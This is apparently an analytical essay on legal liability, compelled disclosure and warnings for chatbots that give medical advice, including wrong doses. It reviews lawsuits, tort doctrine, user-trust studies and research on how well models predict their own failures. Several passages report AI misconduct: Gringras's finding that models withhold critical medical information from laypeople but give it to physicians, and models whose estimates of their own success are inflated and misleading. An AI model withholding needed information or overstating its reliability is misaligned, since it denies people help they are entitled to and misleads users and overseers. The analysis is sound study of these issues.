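On 14 October 2026, Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. The states are suing under their consumer protection laws, according to AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026), which may let them avoid arguing over whether ChatGPT is a product. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that a similar strategy won $942 million from Meta. Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, accuses OpenAI of calling ChatGPT safe "while it's giving dangerous medical advice". OpenAI replied that "no system can be perfect" and pointed to its parental controls and other protections for young users.

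A claim like "safe" is much harder to disprove than one like "98 percent". The FTC does not usually pursue puffery, meaning vague boasts that ordinary people do not take seriously, and Sayyed puts slogans such as "Like an expert in your pocket" in that category. OpenAI could argue that general assurances of safety are puffery too. The states would have a stronger case against specific claims, such as that a particular safeguard works, especially if OpenAI's own tests had shown otherwise. If the states can show that OpenAI promoted its safeguards while knowing that they weaken in long conversations, which it acknowledged only in August 2025, they would have a good example of a half-truth.

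Even if a lawsuit against OpenAI for false claims succeeded completely, users might not learn much about what ChatGPT does badly. A court could order OpenAI to publish its failure rates, as Texas made Pieces disclose its limitations. But it could instead order OpenAI only to stop making the claims, and OpenAI could comply by rewriting its advertisements.

### When the chatbot makes the false statement

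An AI company's chatbot produces far more public statements than its advertisements contain. Two decisions seem to differ on when the company is legally responsible for the chatbot's statements.

In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot wrongly replied that customers could apply for the discount up to 90 days after their ticket was issued, though it linked to a page with the correct policy, which did not allow applications after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets, and Air Canada refused to refund the difference. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and awarded C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. The tribunal rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible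 for its own actions, and saw no reason customers should have to check one part of the airline's website against another.

*Walters v. OpenAI* (2025) was a defamation case that arose when a journalist, Frederick Riehl, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit and it invented an accusation that Mark Walters, a radio host, had embezzled money. Riehl soon established that this was false and never published it. A Georgia trial court granted OpenAI summary judgment. The court found that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact, because OpenAI warned users about errors and ChatGPT had told Riehl that it could not open the link he gave it. The court also found no evidence that OpenAI had been negligent, citing its efforts to reduce errors and warn users, and held that Walters could not recover damages.

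The most important difference is probably that Moffatt believed the chatbot and lost money, whereas Riehl did not believe ChatGPT. Air Canada was also describing its own fares, which it could easily have checked, while OpenAI had no practical way to check everything ChatGPT might say about a stranger. Neither decision binds other courts. *Moffatt* is a good guide for a bank or an airline whose chatbot misstates its own terms, but it is little help with a developer whose chatbot gives a wrong dose.

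In his suit against OpenAI, Scott Winters says, like Moffatt, that he believed the chatbot's answers and suffered for it. OpenAI can point to its label about mistakes, as it pointed to its warnings in *Walters*, and argue that relying on the answers was unreasonable. Winters could reply that he was ill and kept asking the chatbot whether it was sure, whereas Riehl was a journalist who had already seen ChatGPT invent things.

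### Whether the First Amendment allows compelled disclosure

A rule against false claims is on firm constitutional ground. The First Amendment does not protect misleading advertising. Sayyed notes that the Supreme Court confirmed in *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026) that laws against fraud do not automatically face strict scrutiny, the Court's most demanding test. A law that requires an honest company to add a statement needs a separate justification.

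The usual starting point is *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). An Ohio lawyer advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, but did not mention that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court held that Ohio could require him to say so. Under *Zauderer*, a government can make a business disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about its services if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and is not unjustified or unduly burdensome. Several appeals courts also accept other purposes, such as protecting health, but the Supreme Court has not settled whether those purposes are enough.

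In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled against a California law that required notices from clinics that opposed abortion. Licensed clinics had to tell patients that the state offered free or low-cost abortions. The Court held that *Zauderer* did not apply to this notice because it was not about the clinics' own services and abortion is a controversial subject. Unlicensed clinics had to disclose that they had no licence. The Court objected that the state had not shown that this notice was needed and required it in as many as 13 languages, even in advertisements. The Court added that it was not questioning health and safety warnings long considered permissible.

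In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech and misinformation. The court applied strict scrutiny because it found that such reports would reveal a company's opinions on contested subjects.

AI laws have had mixed results in court. In March 2026, a federal judge in California refused to block a state law that makes developers publish a summary of their training data. The developer xAI had argued that the law compelled its speech, but the judge found that it did not require the company to give its opinions about the data. In *Kohls v. Bonta*, another federal judge in California struck down a law on election deepfakes in August 2025. The judge had earlier objected to the law's labelling rule for parody because the required label would have filled the screen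 of the video in dispute.

Under these cases, courts would probably uphold a requirement to disclose a measured error rate. Suppose a law required this notice beside an answer about a child's medicine: "In tests in May, this chatbot got one in eight doses for small children wrong." The notice describes the developer's own service, and a pharmacist could check each dose in the test against a standard reference. The notice also corrects the false impression of reliability that a fluent wrong answer gives, which supports the law even if a court limits *Zauderer* to preventing deception. The developer might object that the government had picked an unfair test. That objection would be serious if experts disagreed about the right answers, as they might with advice on depression, but much weaker for doses. The developer could also cite *X Corp.* and argue that the notice is not commercial speech,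 but the notice is about how well a service works, not which views are hateful.

A notice that "AI chatbots can endanger your child's health" would be harder to defend in court. In *National Association of Wheat Growers v. Bonta* (2023), the Ninth Circuit blocked a required cancer warning for the weedkiller glyphosate because most health agencies did not think it caused cancer. A developer could argue that the chatbot notice also exaggerates a disputed danger. The milder statement "ChatGPT can make mistakes" is true and hardly controversial, so a court would probably allow a law requiring it. A legislature that wants to tell people something more useful is safer requiring a figure than an alarming generalisation.

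Much of the free-speech criticism of the FTC's 2026 proposal concerns a different kind of disclosure from a statement of an AI system's limitations. The digital-rights group EFF (2026) argues that the proposal would make the FTC the judge of which AI outputs are accurate enough, and that the proposal's disclaimers would make this worse. Sayyed has similar worries about forcing a company to describe its design choices as ideological, but thinks a requirement limited to accurate, factual disclosure would avoid the constitutional problem. An error rate for children's doses is a factual disclosure of this kind.

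### The reward for saying nothing

The main objection to relying on a rule against false claims is that companies can obey it by staying silent. Grossman and Milgrom predict that buyers will punish silence, but this depends on buyers noticing what is missing. The economist Alan Mathios studied salad dressings before and after the United States made nutrition labels compulsory in the 1990s. Before the law, low-fat dressings carried labels voluntarily, while most of the fattiest did not. When the law required labels on those too, their sales fell significantly. Many shoppers had evidently not taken a missing label as bad news. A parent with a sick child is even less likely to notice that a chatbot has no published error rate and conclude that it is bad at doses.

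The rule may also discourage testing. Texas investigated Pieces after it published a figure, but had no figure to challenge from a competitor that published nothing. A cautious company lawyer might therefore advise against publishing error rates, or even measuring them, because once the company knows its error rate, a general boast could become a knowing half-truth. Defenders of the rule can answer that hospitals and other large buyers will insist on seeing test results, and can sue if those results are false. That answer works for a hospital with a purchasing department, but not for the parent, who has no contract to negotiate.

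The FTC could close part of this gap by treating a concealed error rate as unfair, as it did with the tractors. But its 2026 proposal suggests that it has little interest in doing so, at least for errors that come from technological limits. If a developer says nothing about doses, the only false statement the parent sees is the wrong dose, and under the reasoning in *Walters*, a general label saying that the system can make mistakes might excuse that too.

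## The case against relying on warnings, and whether people act on them

Suppose the law required a developer to put a notice beside its chatbot's answers about medicine doses, telling users to ask a pharmacist. A tired parent may not read it. If the child falls ill, the developer can point to the notice, and a jury may reduce the damages or refuse them. Critics of warnings object that the notice leaves the child no safer and shifts the blame from the company that built the chatbot to the person who trusted it. They want the law to require a safer product or make the company pay when the product fails.

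### Safer design before a warning

Roberto Martinez ignored a clear warning label on a truck tyre. The label said never to mount the tyre on a rim half an inch too large, and it had a picture of an exploding tyre throwing a worker into the air. Martinez used such a rim anyway and leaned over the tyre as he worked, and it exploded. In the Texas Supreme Court case *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire Co. v. Martinez* (1998), the manufacturer argued that the tyre could not be defective if it was safe for anyone who followed the label.

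The court disagreed and upheld an award of more than $4 million. Martinez had just taken a tyre of the same size off the rim, so he thought the new one would fit, and his employer had not given him a working mounting machine. His expert testified that a stronger wire in the tyre's edge would have prevented the explosion. Competitors were using such a wire by the early 1980s, and the manufacturer adopted it in 1991, a year after making Martinez's tyre.

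The judges relied on comment l to section 2 of the *Restatement (Third)*. Under this comment, a maker that can reasonably design a risk out of a product must do so if a warning would leave much of the risk in place. People may not see a warning, may not be paying attention, or may not care enough to follow it. The drafters give the example of a worker who slips from the back step of a moving garbage truck and loses a foot in the compactor. Large red letters on the truck told workers to keep their hands and feet away, but the warning could not prevent the slip, and a guard over the blade might have prevented the injury.

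Martinez could know that mismatched tyres explode without knowing that his was mismatched, much as a parent can know that a chatbot gets doses wrong without knowing that this dose is wrong. A safer chatbot might ask for the child's weight and take the dose from a reference table that pharmacists have checked, instead of generating a number. If a developer could reasonably build that chatbot, a notice that it gets one dose in eight wrong would not excuse the developer for leaving the table out.

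The parent's lawyers would have to show that the redesign's added safety outweighs its drawbacks, including any loss of usefulness. That looks possible for common medicines but is much harder for a question about a rare metabolic disorder, for which no such table may exist. Comment l also provides that when nobody can reasonably design a risk away, adequate warnings will normally be enough. The preference for design therefore still relies on warnings for the risks that engineers cannot remove, and a general-purpose model has many of those.

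### The critique of mandated disclosure

The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider have made the broadest attack on disclosure, beginning with *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011). They argue that a disclosure rule helps only if lawmakers choose the right facts, the company presents them clearly, and the reader notices them, understands them and makes a better decision because of them.

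Ben-Shahar and Schneider add that legislators consider disclosures one at a time, although people meet them all together. A parent who could easily read one notice about doses also has the chatbot's terms of service, its privacy policy and the leaflet in the medicine box to read, and has good reason to skip most of them.

Sales of fatty salad dressings fell under compulsory labelling, which suggests that the critique goes too far for simple figures. But a shopper comparing two bottles has an easy decision and an alternative on the same shelf, whereas a parent asking an AI system about a feverish child at two in the morning has one answer and no obvious alternative. The critique is also weaker for a hospital's purchasing department, whose staff are paid to read disclosures.

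### Compensation for malfunctions

If warnings often fail, the law could concentrate on compensating the people whom AI systems injure. A claimant in a negligence case normally needs evidence that the developer was careless, which usually means finding an expert who understands how the company trained and tested its model. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026, *Yale Journal on Regulation*) proposes a malfunction doctrine. Under this doctrine, a claimant who shows that a model behaved in a clearly flawed way could take the case to a jury without any other evidence of carelessness. The jury could find for the claimant but would not have to.

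Many courts already allow something similar in product cases, for example when the brakes of a new car fail on its first drive. Ramakrishnan thinks AI cases need the rule even more, because few people outside the developers have the necessary expertise. Many who do used to work for the developers or depend on them for access to their models.

Ramakrishnan suggests two tests for a malfunction. A court could ask whether the model did something that would be a crime or an intentional wrong if a person did it, such as encouraging a suicide. It could also ask whether the model violated a clear expectation of safety. A person who gave a wrong dose would usually have made an honest mistake, so the parent would usually have to rely on the second test.

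A warning could then defeat the claim. A parent who had read that the app gets one dose in eight wrong could hardly say they expected every dose to be right. Developers might weaken the doctrine by displaying warnings that lower users' expectations, which would shift blame in the way the critics want to prevent. Courts could resist this by asking what an app that offers doses ought to do, regardless of its warnings.

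Ramakrishnan also concedes that any liability for harm gives developers a reason not to look for risks or publish them. Legislatures could impose extra damages on a developer that failed to investigate or disclose a harm, but Ramakrishnan doubts this would be enough and concludes that regulators must be able to require investigation before anyone gets hurt. Compensation therefore does not remove the need for disclosure, because somebody still has to find out that the chatbot gets one dose in eight wrong, even if no parent reads the figure.

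### Proving that a warning would have helped

Critics ask whether warnings change people's behavior, and courts have to ask whether a warning would have changed what one injured person did. An engineer can test whether a faulty fuel tank caused an explosion, but nobody can rerun the event to see how the injured person would have responded to a different label. Plaintiff Magazine's *“Fair” warning* observes that how the person would have responded is a question of psychology.

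Geistfeld (1997), in *Inadequate Product Warnings and Causation*, explains that the difficulty depends on the kind of warning. Some warnings give instructions for using a product safely. If a reasonable person would have followed the instruction, a court can fairly infer that it would have prevented the injury. Other warnings disclose a risk that remains however carefully people use the product, such as an allergic reaction, and can help only if someone decides to do without it. Suppose such a warning deters buyers as much as a 10% price rise would. Most would still buy the product, and an injured buyer would have only her own word to show that she would have been one of the few who did not.

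On this analysis, the wording of the notice affects the lawsuit. "This app gets one in eight doses wrong" discloses a risk, and a parent who sues because that warning was missing may have to show that they would have stopped using the app if they had seen it. "Ask a pharmacist before giving any dose" is an instruction, and a jury can easily believe that a careful parent would have followed it.

Many courts avoid the problem by presuming that people would have heeded a proper warning, as the Fifth Circuit did for Anita Reyes's parents. A company can sometimes rebut this heeding presumption. Winston & Strawn's *The Heeding Presumption's Evolving Role in Pharma Suits* describes a case under Missouri law in which the court held the presumption rebutted because a doctor testified that fuller instructions would not have changed the choice of implant. Geistfeld would keep the presumption, because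 without it makers would rarely pay damages for concealing unavoidable risks and would have too little reason to disclose them.

Other courts refuse to presume that a person would have followed a warning. Nichols, in *The Heeding Presumption In South Carolina*, discusses decisions from Montana in 1993 and Nevada in 2009, in which the judges pointed out that people often ignore warnings or never read them. The Nevada court added that the law should push companies to make safer products rather than rely more on warnings. Nichols would use the presumption only when the claimant has died or cannot testify, or when an injured worker may have had no real choice about obeying a warning. That approach might help the parents of Zane Shamblin but not Scott Winters, who can tell a jury what he would have done.

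Twerski and Cohen (2010), in *Resolving the Dilemma of Nonjusticiable Causation in Failure-to-Warn Litigation*, reject both the rule that plaintiffs must prove they would have heeded a warning and the rule that courts presume they would have. Suppose wrong doses harm 100 children, and a notice would have led 30 of the parents to check the dose first. A court that requires each family to prove its case as more likely than not would compensate nobody, because any given parent would probably have ignored the notice. A court that presumes heeding would compensate all 100 families, 70 of them for harm the notice would not have prevented. Twerski and Cohen would pay every family a share based on the chance that a warning would have helped and how seriously the company was at fault. If the share depended only on that chance, each family would get 30% of its losses, and the total would roughly match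 the harm caused by the missing notice.

That solution needs the figure of 30%, which has to come from experiments. A developer that hosts its own chatbot could run a good experiment by showing a notice to a random half of its users and comparing what the two groups did. Chatbots also leave better records than doctors do. Gringras notes in *Defensive AI* that disputes over what a doctor told a patient depend on memory, whereas a court can read every word of a conversation with a chatbot. If the transcripts show that Winters repeatedly asked ChatGPT whether it was certain, they are some evidence that he would have listened if it had said no.

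### How people judge a chatbot's answers

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues tested how well 301 people in the United States could spot errors in answers from three models that are now old. Each person saw 40 questions and estimated the chance that the model's answer was right. The models' internal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with discrimination scores of about 0.75 to 0.78, where 0.5 is chance. People who read the models' ordinary explanations scored only about 0.6. In a further experiment, longer explanations made people more confident but no better at spotting errors.

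Medical answers are no easier to judge. For *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) took 150 questions from HealthTap, a site where doctors answer patients, and had GPT-3 answer them. Four physicians rated 56% of the AI answers as high in accuracy and 44% as low. Then 96 people each rated ten answers without knowing who had written them. They accepted 87% of the low-accuracy AI answers as valid, compared with 95% of the high-accuracy ones and 81% of the doctors' answers. On a five-point scale, their willingness to follow the advice averaged 3.85 for low-accuracy AI answers and 3.68 for doctors' answers, a difference small enough to be chance.

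These figures are less alarming than they look, because the low-accuracy group included answers that most of the physicians had marked "maybe" instead of wrong. The participants were also only imagining themselves as patients. Shekar and colleagues also tested the effect of labels by telling 100 people, at random, that the answers came from a doctor, from an AI, or from a doctor with AI assistance. People trusted the accurate AI answers more if they thought a doctor had written them, but the researchers found no such effect for the inaccurate answers. This suggests that the AI notice that Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires could reduce trust in accurate answers without making people more wary of inaccurate ones.

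*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment with 308 people on difficult factual questions. When a language model answered without an explanation or sources, participants agreed with it 78% of the time if it was wrong and 67% of the time if it was right. The researchers deliberately picked questions that most people get wrong, so the result does not show that errors are generally more convincing than correct answers. Still, people cannot be expected to catch an error that matches what they already believe.

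A warning could hardly have fixed the problem in the Oxford study, where people left out symptoms when they consulted a chatbot. According to JUCM's *Chatbots Practicing Medicine Poorly*, participants made no better decisions with a chatbot than with ordinary sources such as web searches. Two of them described similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain, and the chatbot told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to get emergency care. A warning about accuracy would not have told anyone which details to mention. A chatbot that asked for those details might have done better, which supports the critics who want safer design.

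### Professionals who follow wrong advice

A hospital can require its staff to check a model's output, but trained people also accept wrong advice. In a trial published in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues gave 457 American clinicians cases of acute respiratory failure to diagnose. Without AI, the clinicians' diagnoses were 73% accurate. Predictions from a deliberately biased model cut their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Some clinicians also saw which parts of the X-ray had driven the model's prediction. This could have exposed the bias, but accuracy still fell by 9.1 points.

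Training people to use AI does not reliably solve the problem either. In a 2025 trial, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course on using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Half worked through six cases with sound recommendations from a chatbot and averaged 84.9%. The other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the cases and averaged 73.3%. The wrong advice lowered scores considerably even though 20 hours of instruction is a far stronger warning than any label.

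Experts can also be too suspicious. Shekar and colleagues asked physicians to rate the AI's and the doctors' answers. Six physicians who did not know the source rated the two about equally, but three who did know gave the AI significantly lower marks. Nine people are too few to settle much, but a prominent label could make a doctor dismiss good advice.

These results weaken an assumption behind the learned-intermediary rule, that a professional who has been told of a risk will catch the error. Warning the hospital can still help. A hospital that knows about the dosing errors can install software that checks every suggested dose against a reference table, however tired the doctor is.

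### Vanishing disclaimers and overwarning

Medical disclaimers have almost disappeared from chatbots' answers. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, tested successive generations of models on 500 medical questions and 1,500 medical images. The share of outputs containing a disclaimer fell from 26.3% in 2022 to 0.97% in 2025 for language models, and from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025 for models that interpret images. The researchers want developers to bring disclaimers back and fit them to the clinical context of each answer.

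It is hard to say how much patients have lost, because Sharma and colleagues counted phrases in the models' outputs and did not test whether disclaimers changed what anyone did. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) raises the possibility that disclaimers backfire, because readers may take a line such as "this may be inaccurate" as a sign of honesty and become less cautious.

Critics blame the courts for encouraging too many warnings. After an injury, it is easy to think of a warning that the company left out. Twerski and Henderson, the law professors who served as reporters for the *Restatement (Third)*, complain that a warning claim can reach a jury on little more than rhetoric. According to Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, they would require a "reasonable alternative warning", just as a design claim requires a reasonable alternative design. The parent could propose the notice about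 one wrong dose in eight. Winters would find it harder to propose a specific one, because it is unclear whether OpenAI had measured how often GPT-4o misjudged symptoms like his. Geistfeld is less worried about juries and doubts that judging a warning is harder than deciding where a pickup truck's fuel tank should go.

Gringras, a public health researcher at Harvard, describes a more dangerous kind of caution, in which a chatbot leaves out the medical danger. Suppose a patient reports persistent headaches, trouble with side vision and unexplained weight loss, which together suggest a tumour of the pituitary gland. The chatbot tells the patient only that headaches are common and that screens strain the eyes. When a physician asks about the same symptoms, it names the possible tumour and recommends an urgent scan. Gringras reports finding this pattern in six leading models, which withheld critical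 information from laypeople but gave it to people who identified themselves as physicians or wrote like them.

Gringras calls this "defensive AI" and argues that companies are exchanging one legal risk for another. Under American law, a company that chooses to help someone can be liable if its carelessness increases the danger to that person, for example by reassuring a patient who would otherwise have seen a doctor. Claimants would not have to propose a safer design, because the same product already gives physicians the fuller answer. Gringras does not predict that courts will accept this theory. A question written in a physician's style may also give the model more information, which would weaken the comparison.

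Chatbots can withhold medical information, as Gringras describes, while also dropping disclaimers, because an answer can leave out both the diagnosis and the advice to see a doctor. Withholding is also the greater danger of a badly drafted disclosure duty, since a developer that fears liability for every wrong answer could make its chatbot say less about medicine. Gringras notes that more than 580,000 health questions a day come from places with poor access to a hospital, where "see a doctor" may be the least useful reply.

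### Warnings about a particular answer

Defenders of disclosure can accept most of this evidence but reply that it counts only against routine notices, and that a specific warning at the right moment might still work. Steyvers and colleagues tested part of this idea in a further experiment. When an explanation began with words such as "I am not sure", people's confidence in the answer fell sharply. The researchers then simulated a system whose wording always matched the model's internal confidence by keeping only the responses where the two matched. For these responses, people's confidence tracked the model's accuracy more closely, and people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

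On the multiple-choice questions, though, the participants' own answers did not become more accurate. They had learned when to doubt the model but had no better answers of their own. Across these experiments, they accepted the model's answer 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of the same questions. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) cites an earlier study in which numerical confidence scores likewise improved people's trust but not their decisions.

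Other experiments are more encouraging. In 2024, Sunnie Kim and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less often and got more questions right. In the experiment with difficult factual questions, people relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or its explanation contained visible inconsistencies. Unlike a general disclaimer, sources and inconsistencies gave people something to check.

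*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) tested a standing disclaimer alongside more specific signals. Its 400 participants solved logic problems and made estimates, such as the number of chickpeas in a picture, and could revise their answers after seeing a model's advice. Some saw a disclaimer about the limits of language models. Others saw highlighting on the words the model was least sure of, or had to work out the answer from advice that only implied it. These measures reduced people's reliance on bad advice, but generally did not make them better at deciding when to follow the model. The specific signals were therefore no clear improvement on the disclaimer, although the researchers acknowledge that the disclaimer's effect may not last.

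Hospitals have used timely warnings for much longer, in the software that doctors use to prescribe drugs. In 2009, Marilyn Paterno and colleagues compared drug-interaction alerts at two hospitals. One displayed all its alerts in the same way, and its clinicians accepted 34% of the most serious ones. The other graded its alerts by severity, and its clinicians accepted all of the most serious ones because the software blocked the order until they cancelled one of the drugs. That design is safer, but mainly because of the block rather than the warning. Clinicians could dismiss the moderately serious alerts, and they accepted 10% of those at the hospital without grading and 29% at the hospital with it. Even with grading, they dismissed about seven in ten.

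Unlike participants in the quiz experiments, a parent can phone a pharmacist. Suppose a notice beside each dose tells parents to do so, half of them do, and pharmacists catch every error. Of 100 wrong doses, 50 would still reach a child. Preventing the other 50 easily justifies the notice, but a checked reference table might prevent nearly all 100, so a developer that could build one should not escape liability by displaying the notice.

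For questions that no table covers, the notice may be the best protection available, though parents must make about eight calls for every error that a pharmacist catches. If a better model got only one dose in a thousand wrong, they would have to make about a thousand calls per error, and most would soon stop phoning. A warning could then help only if it appeared just on the few doubtful answers, which the developer would need some way to identify.

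## Whether a model can predict its own failures

The simplest way to flag doubtful doses is to ask the model how likely it is to be right and show a warning when the figure is low. This works only if the figure tends to be lower for wrong doses than for right ones. Much of the research on this uses general knowledge questions, and other studies use maths, science, law or computer programming, so the evidence on doses is indirect.

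The timing of the estimate also matters. An estimate made before an attempt could send the parent to a pharmacist before a plausible dose appears on the screen. A falling estimate during a task could stop an AI agent, a model that carries out a job in many steps, before it does damage. An estimate made afterwards comes too late for that, but errors should be easier to spot because the model can examine its finished answer.

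### Before the attempt

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) tested models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families on 1,140 short Python programming tasks. They asked each model how likely it was to solve each task in one try, warning that failure would have very serious consequences, and separately had it attempt the task. They turned off hidden reasoning in the models that have it, so that those models couldn't solve a task before giving an estimate.

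Every model overestimated its success rate, though most did better than chance at telling the tasks they would solve from the ones they would fail. More capable models were not generally better at this. In the Claude family, overconfidence fell as capability rose, and the models seemed to get better at telling the two kinds of task apart, but the Llama and GPT families had no such trend. Most of the Claude models were still worse at telling them apart than several Llama and GPT models. The newest models tested, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are now more than a year old. The results give a regulator little reason to assume that a more capable model's confidence will be more informative.

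### Nine contracts

Barkan and colleagues then offered each model nine programming contracts in a row. A model that accepted a contract earned $1 for working code and lost $1 for faulty code, and it learned the result before the next offer. Half the contracts were for tasks the model could solve, so a model that accepted every contract would break even on average, the same result as declining them all. A model that perfectly predicted its own successes and failures would earn an average of 50 cents per contract. The researchers ran 512 sequences, one for every possible order of solvable and unsolvable tasks.

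GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour over the nine contracts and made almost no profit. Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half the offers by the fifth contract, and its profits rose, but it had become no better at telling solvable tasks from unsolvable ones. The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more by the end, but had become only slightly better at telling the tasks apart.

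A model can earn more by declining more tasks, even if it gets no better at judging which ones it can solve. Suppose it gains $1 for each contract it completes and loses $1 for each it fails, and that it can solve five of ten tasks. It gives itself a 90% chance on four of the solvable tasks and two of the unsolvable ones, and a 70% chance on the other four. If it accepts every task it rates above 50%, it takes all ten, wins five, loses five and breaks even. If, after some losses, it accepts only the tasks it rates at 90%, it takes six, wins four, loses two and finishes $2 ahead. Its ranking of the tasks has not changed, and its discrimination score is still 0.7. Declining tasks would not have helped if its estimates had been no better than chance, because it would have turned down solvable tasks as often as unsolvable ones.

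Each of the real models accepted contracts fairly consistently when its stated probability of success was above some cut-off. Their choices made sense given their own estimates, but those estimates were too high. Even after repeated failures, every model predicted success on more than half the tasks.

The developer of a dosing chatbot could copy the successful models by raising the level of stated confidence below which the chatbot shows a warning. This would flag more wrong doses without improving the model's judgment, but it would also flag more correct ones.

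The contracts were in one respect easier to judge than a parent's questions, because the researchers drew them from tasks that all the tested models had solved or all had failed, with small adjustments for two models released later. A model could therefore do well by recognising tasks that are hard for any model, without detecting any weakness specific to itself.

### During and after the attempt

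For their last experiment, Barkan and colleagues gave ten models, five from OpenAI and five from Anthropic, 499 multi-step software repairs. They asked each model for a new estimate of its chance of success after every tool call, such as running a command, and again after it submitted its work. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, although the researchers had expected the estimates to improve as the models became familiar with each task. Only GPT-4o, the weakest of the ten, became much less overconfident. The Sonnet models' confidence rose quickly on repairs that would succeed, which at first helped separate successes from failures, but later it rose slowly on the failing repairs too. After submission, only four of the ten models separated successes from failures significantly better than at the first step. Models that reason at length before answering did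 no better than the others.

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 100 harder software tasks. A second copy of each model estimated whether the first would succeed. Before the work began, the second copy could read the existing code but not run it. Partway through, it saw the work so far. Afterwards, it reviewed the finished change, with either ordinary instructions or instructions to look for bugs. In the table, the first figure in each cell is overconfidence in percentage points, with a minus sign for underconfidence. The second is discrimination, where 0.5 is chance.

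| Time of the estimate | GPT-5.2-Codex (solved 35%) | Gemini 3 Pro (solved 22%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (solved 27%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the work | +35; 0.62 | +77; 0.53 | +37; 0.64 |
| Three-quarters of the way through | +12; 0.53 | +45; 0.64 | −10; 0.52 |
| After the work, ordinary review | +39; 0.58 | +55; 0.51 | +34; 0.55 |
| After the work, looking for bugs | +26; 0.55 | +40; 0.57 | +20; 0.64 |

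All three models were slightly better at telling their successes from their failures before doing the work than in an ordinary review afterwards, perhaps because a tidy-looking change is reassuring even when it is wrong. With only 100 tasks, the difference could be due to chance. GPT scored 0.62, for example, but its true score could plausibly be anywhere from 0.50 to 0.75.

Claude's doubts during the work were no more useful. Three-quarters of the way through, its average estimate of its chance of success had dropped to 17%, but the drop was about as large on tasks that would succeed as on tasks that would fail. A company that stopped the agent because of these low estimates would have been about as likely to discard good work as bad.

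Telling the models to look for bugs made all of them less overconfident. But it lowered GPT's estimates by almost the same amount on good and bad work, and Kaddour and colleagues found that statistically correcting the original estimates would have reduced the overconfidence further. Such a correction does not help a user find the errors.

Even a flag with the best discrimination score in the table, 0.64, would be a poor warning for parents. Suppose a chatbot answers 800 questions about doses and gets 100 wrong. The flag might mark 50 of the wrong doses and 154 of the right ones. Half the wrong doses would then reach parents without a flag, and about three in four flags would be false alarms.

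### Underconfidence on easy questions

Kaddour and colleagues chose tasks that the models usually failed, and models are most overconfident on hard tasks. In a preregistered study, *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) found that models' confidence exceeded their accuracy on average across a range of tests. The gap was widest on difficult tests, while on easy ones the models were substantially underconfident.

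Overconfidence is harder to correct when a model is underconfident on other questions. Suppose a chatbot gets 95% of doses right for common fever medicines but states 85% confidence, and gets 40% right for rare disorders but states 75%. If the developer subtracts 20 points from every figure, the chatbot will state 65% for the common medicines, which is far too low, and 55% for the rare disorders, which is still too high. The developer would need test results for both groups of questions. Underconfidence would also cause parents to see unnecessary warnings on routine doses that are nearly always correct.

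Models also err in different directions. *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, an interim research report, is fairly positive about how well recent leading models assess their own knowledge and act on the result. But some of these models tend to be overconfident and others underconfident, so a correction that works for one may not work for another.

### General difficulty and a model's own ability

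A model can predict its failures better than chance just by recognising hard questions. That would still help a parent who asks about a rare metabolic disorder, but it would not catch an unusual weakness, such as mistakes in converting a child's weight from pounds to kilograms by a model that handles difficult pharmacology well.

*LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (Moran and Whiting, 2026) tested whether models can detect their own weaknesses. It asked 20 models whether they could answer questions from six benchmarks covering general knowledge, law, maths and scientific programming, then checked whether they could. The models ranged from older ones such as Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o to Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and included several open models. On the factual questions, the models largely agreed about which looked hard and differed mainly in how readily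 they said they could answer.

To see how the researchers separated the two kinds of knowledge, imagine that Model A is good at children's doses and bad at drug interactions, while Model B is the reverse. If each could judge its own ability, A would predict success only on the dosing questions and B only on the interaction questions. When they disagreed, the model that predicted success would usually answer correctly and the other would usually answer incorrectly. If both judged only how hard a question looked, they would disagree mainly because one predicted success more readily, and that model would have no special advantage on those questions.

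Moran and Whiting tested, for every pair of models, whether the more confident one did better. They expressed the result as a correlation, where 1 would mean that it always did and 0 that confidence made no difference. The average was 0.037 on general knowledge, 0.025 on a set of olympiad maths problems and 0.072 on another maths set. On these figures, Claude's statements about what it can do describe Gemini's performance about as well as Claude's own.

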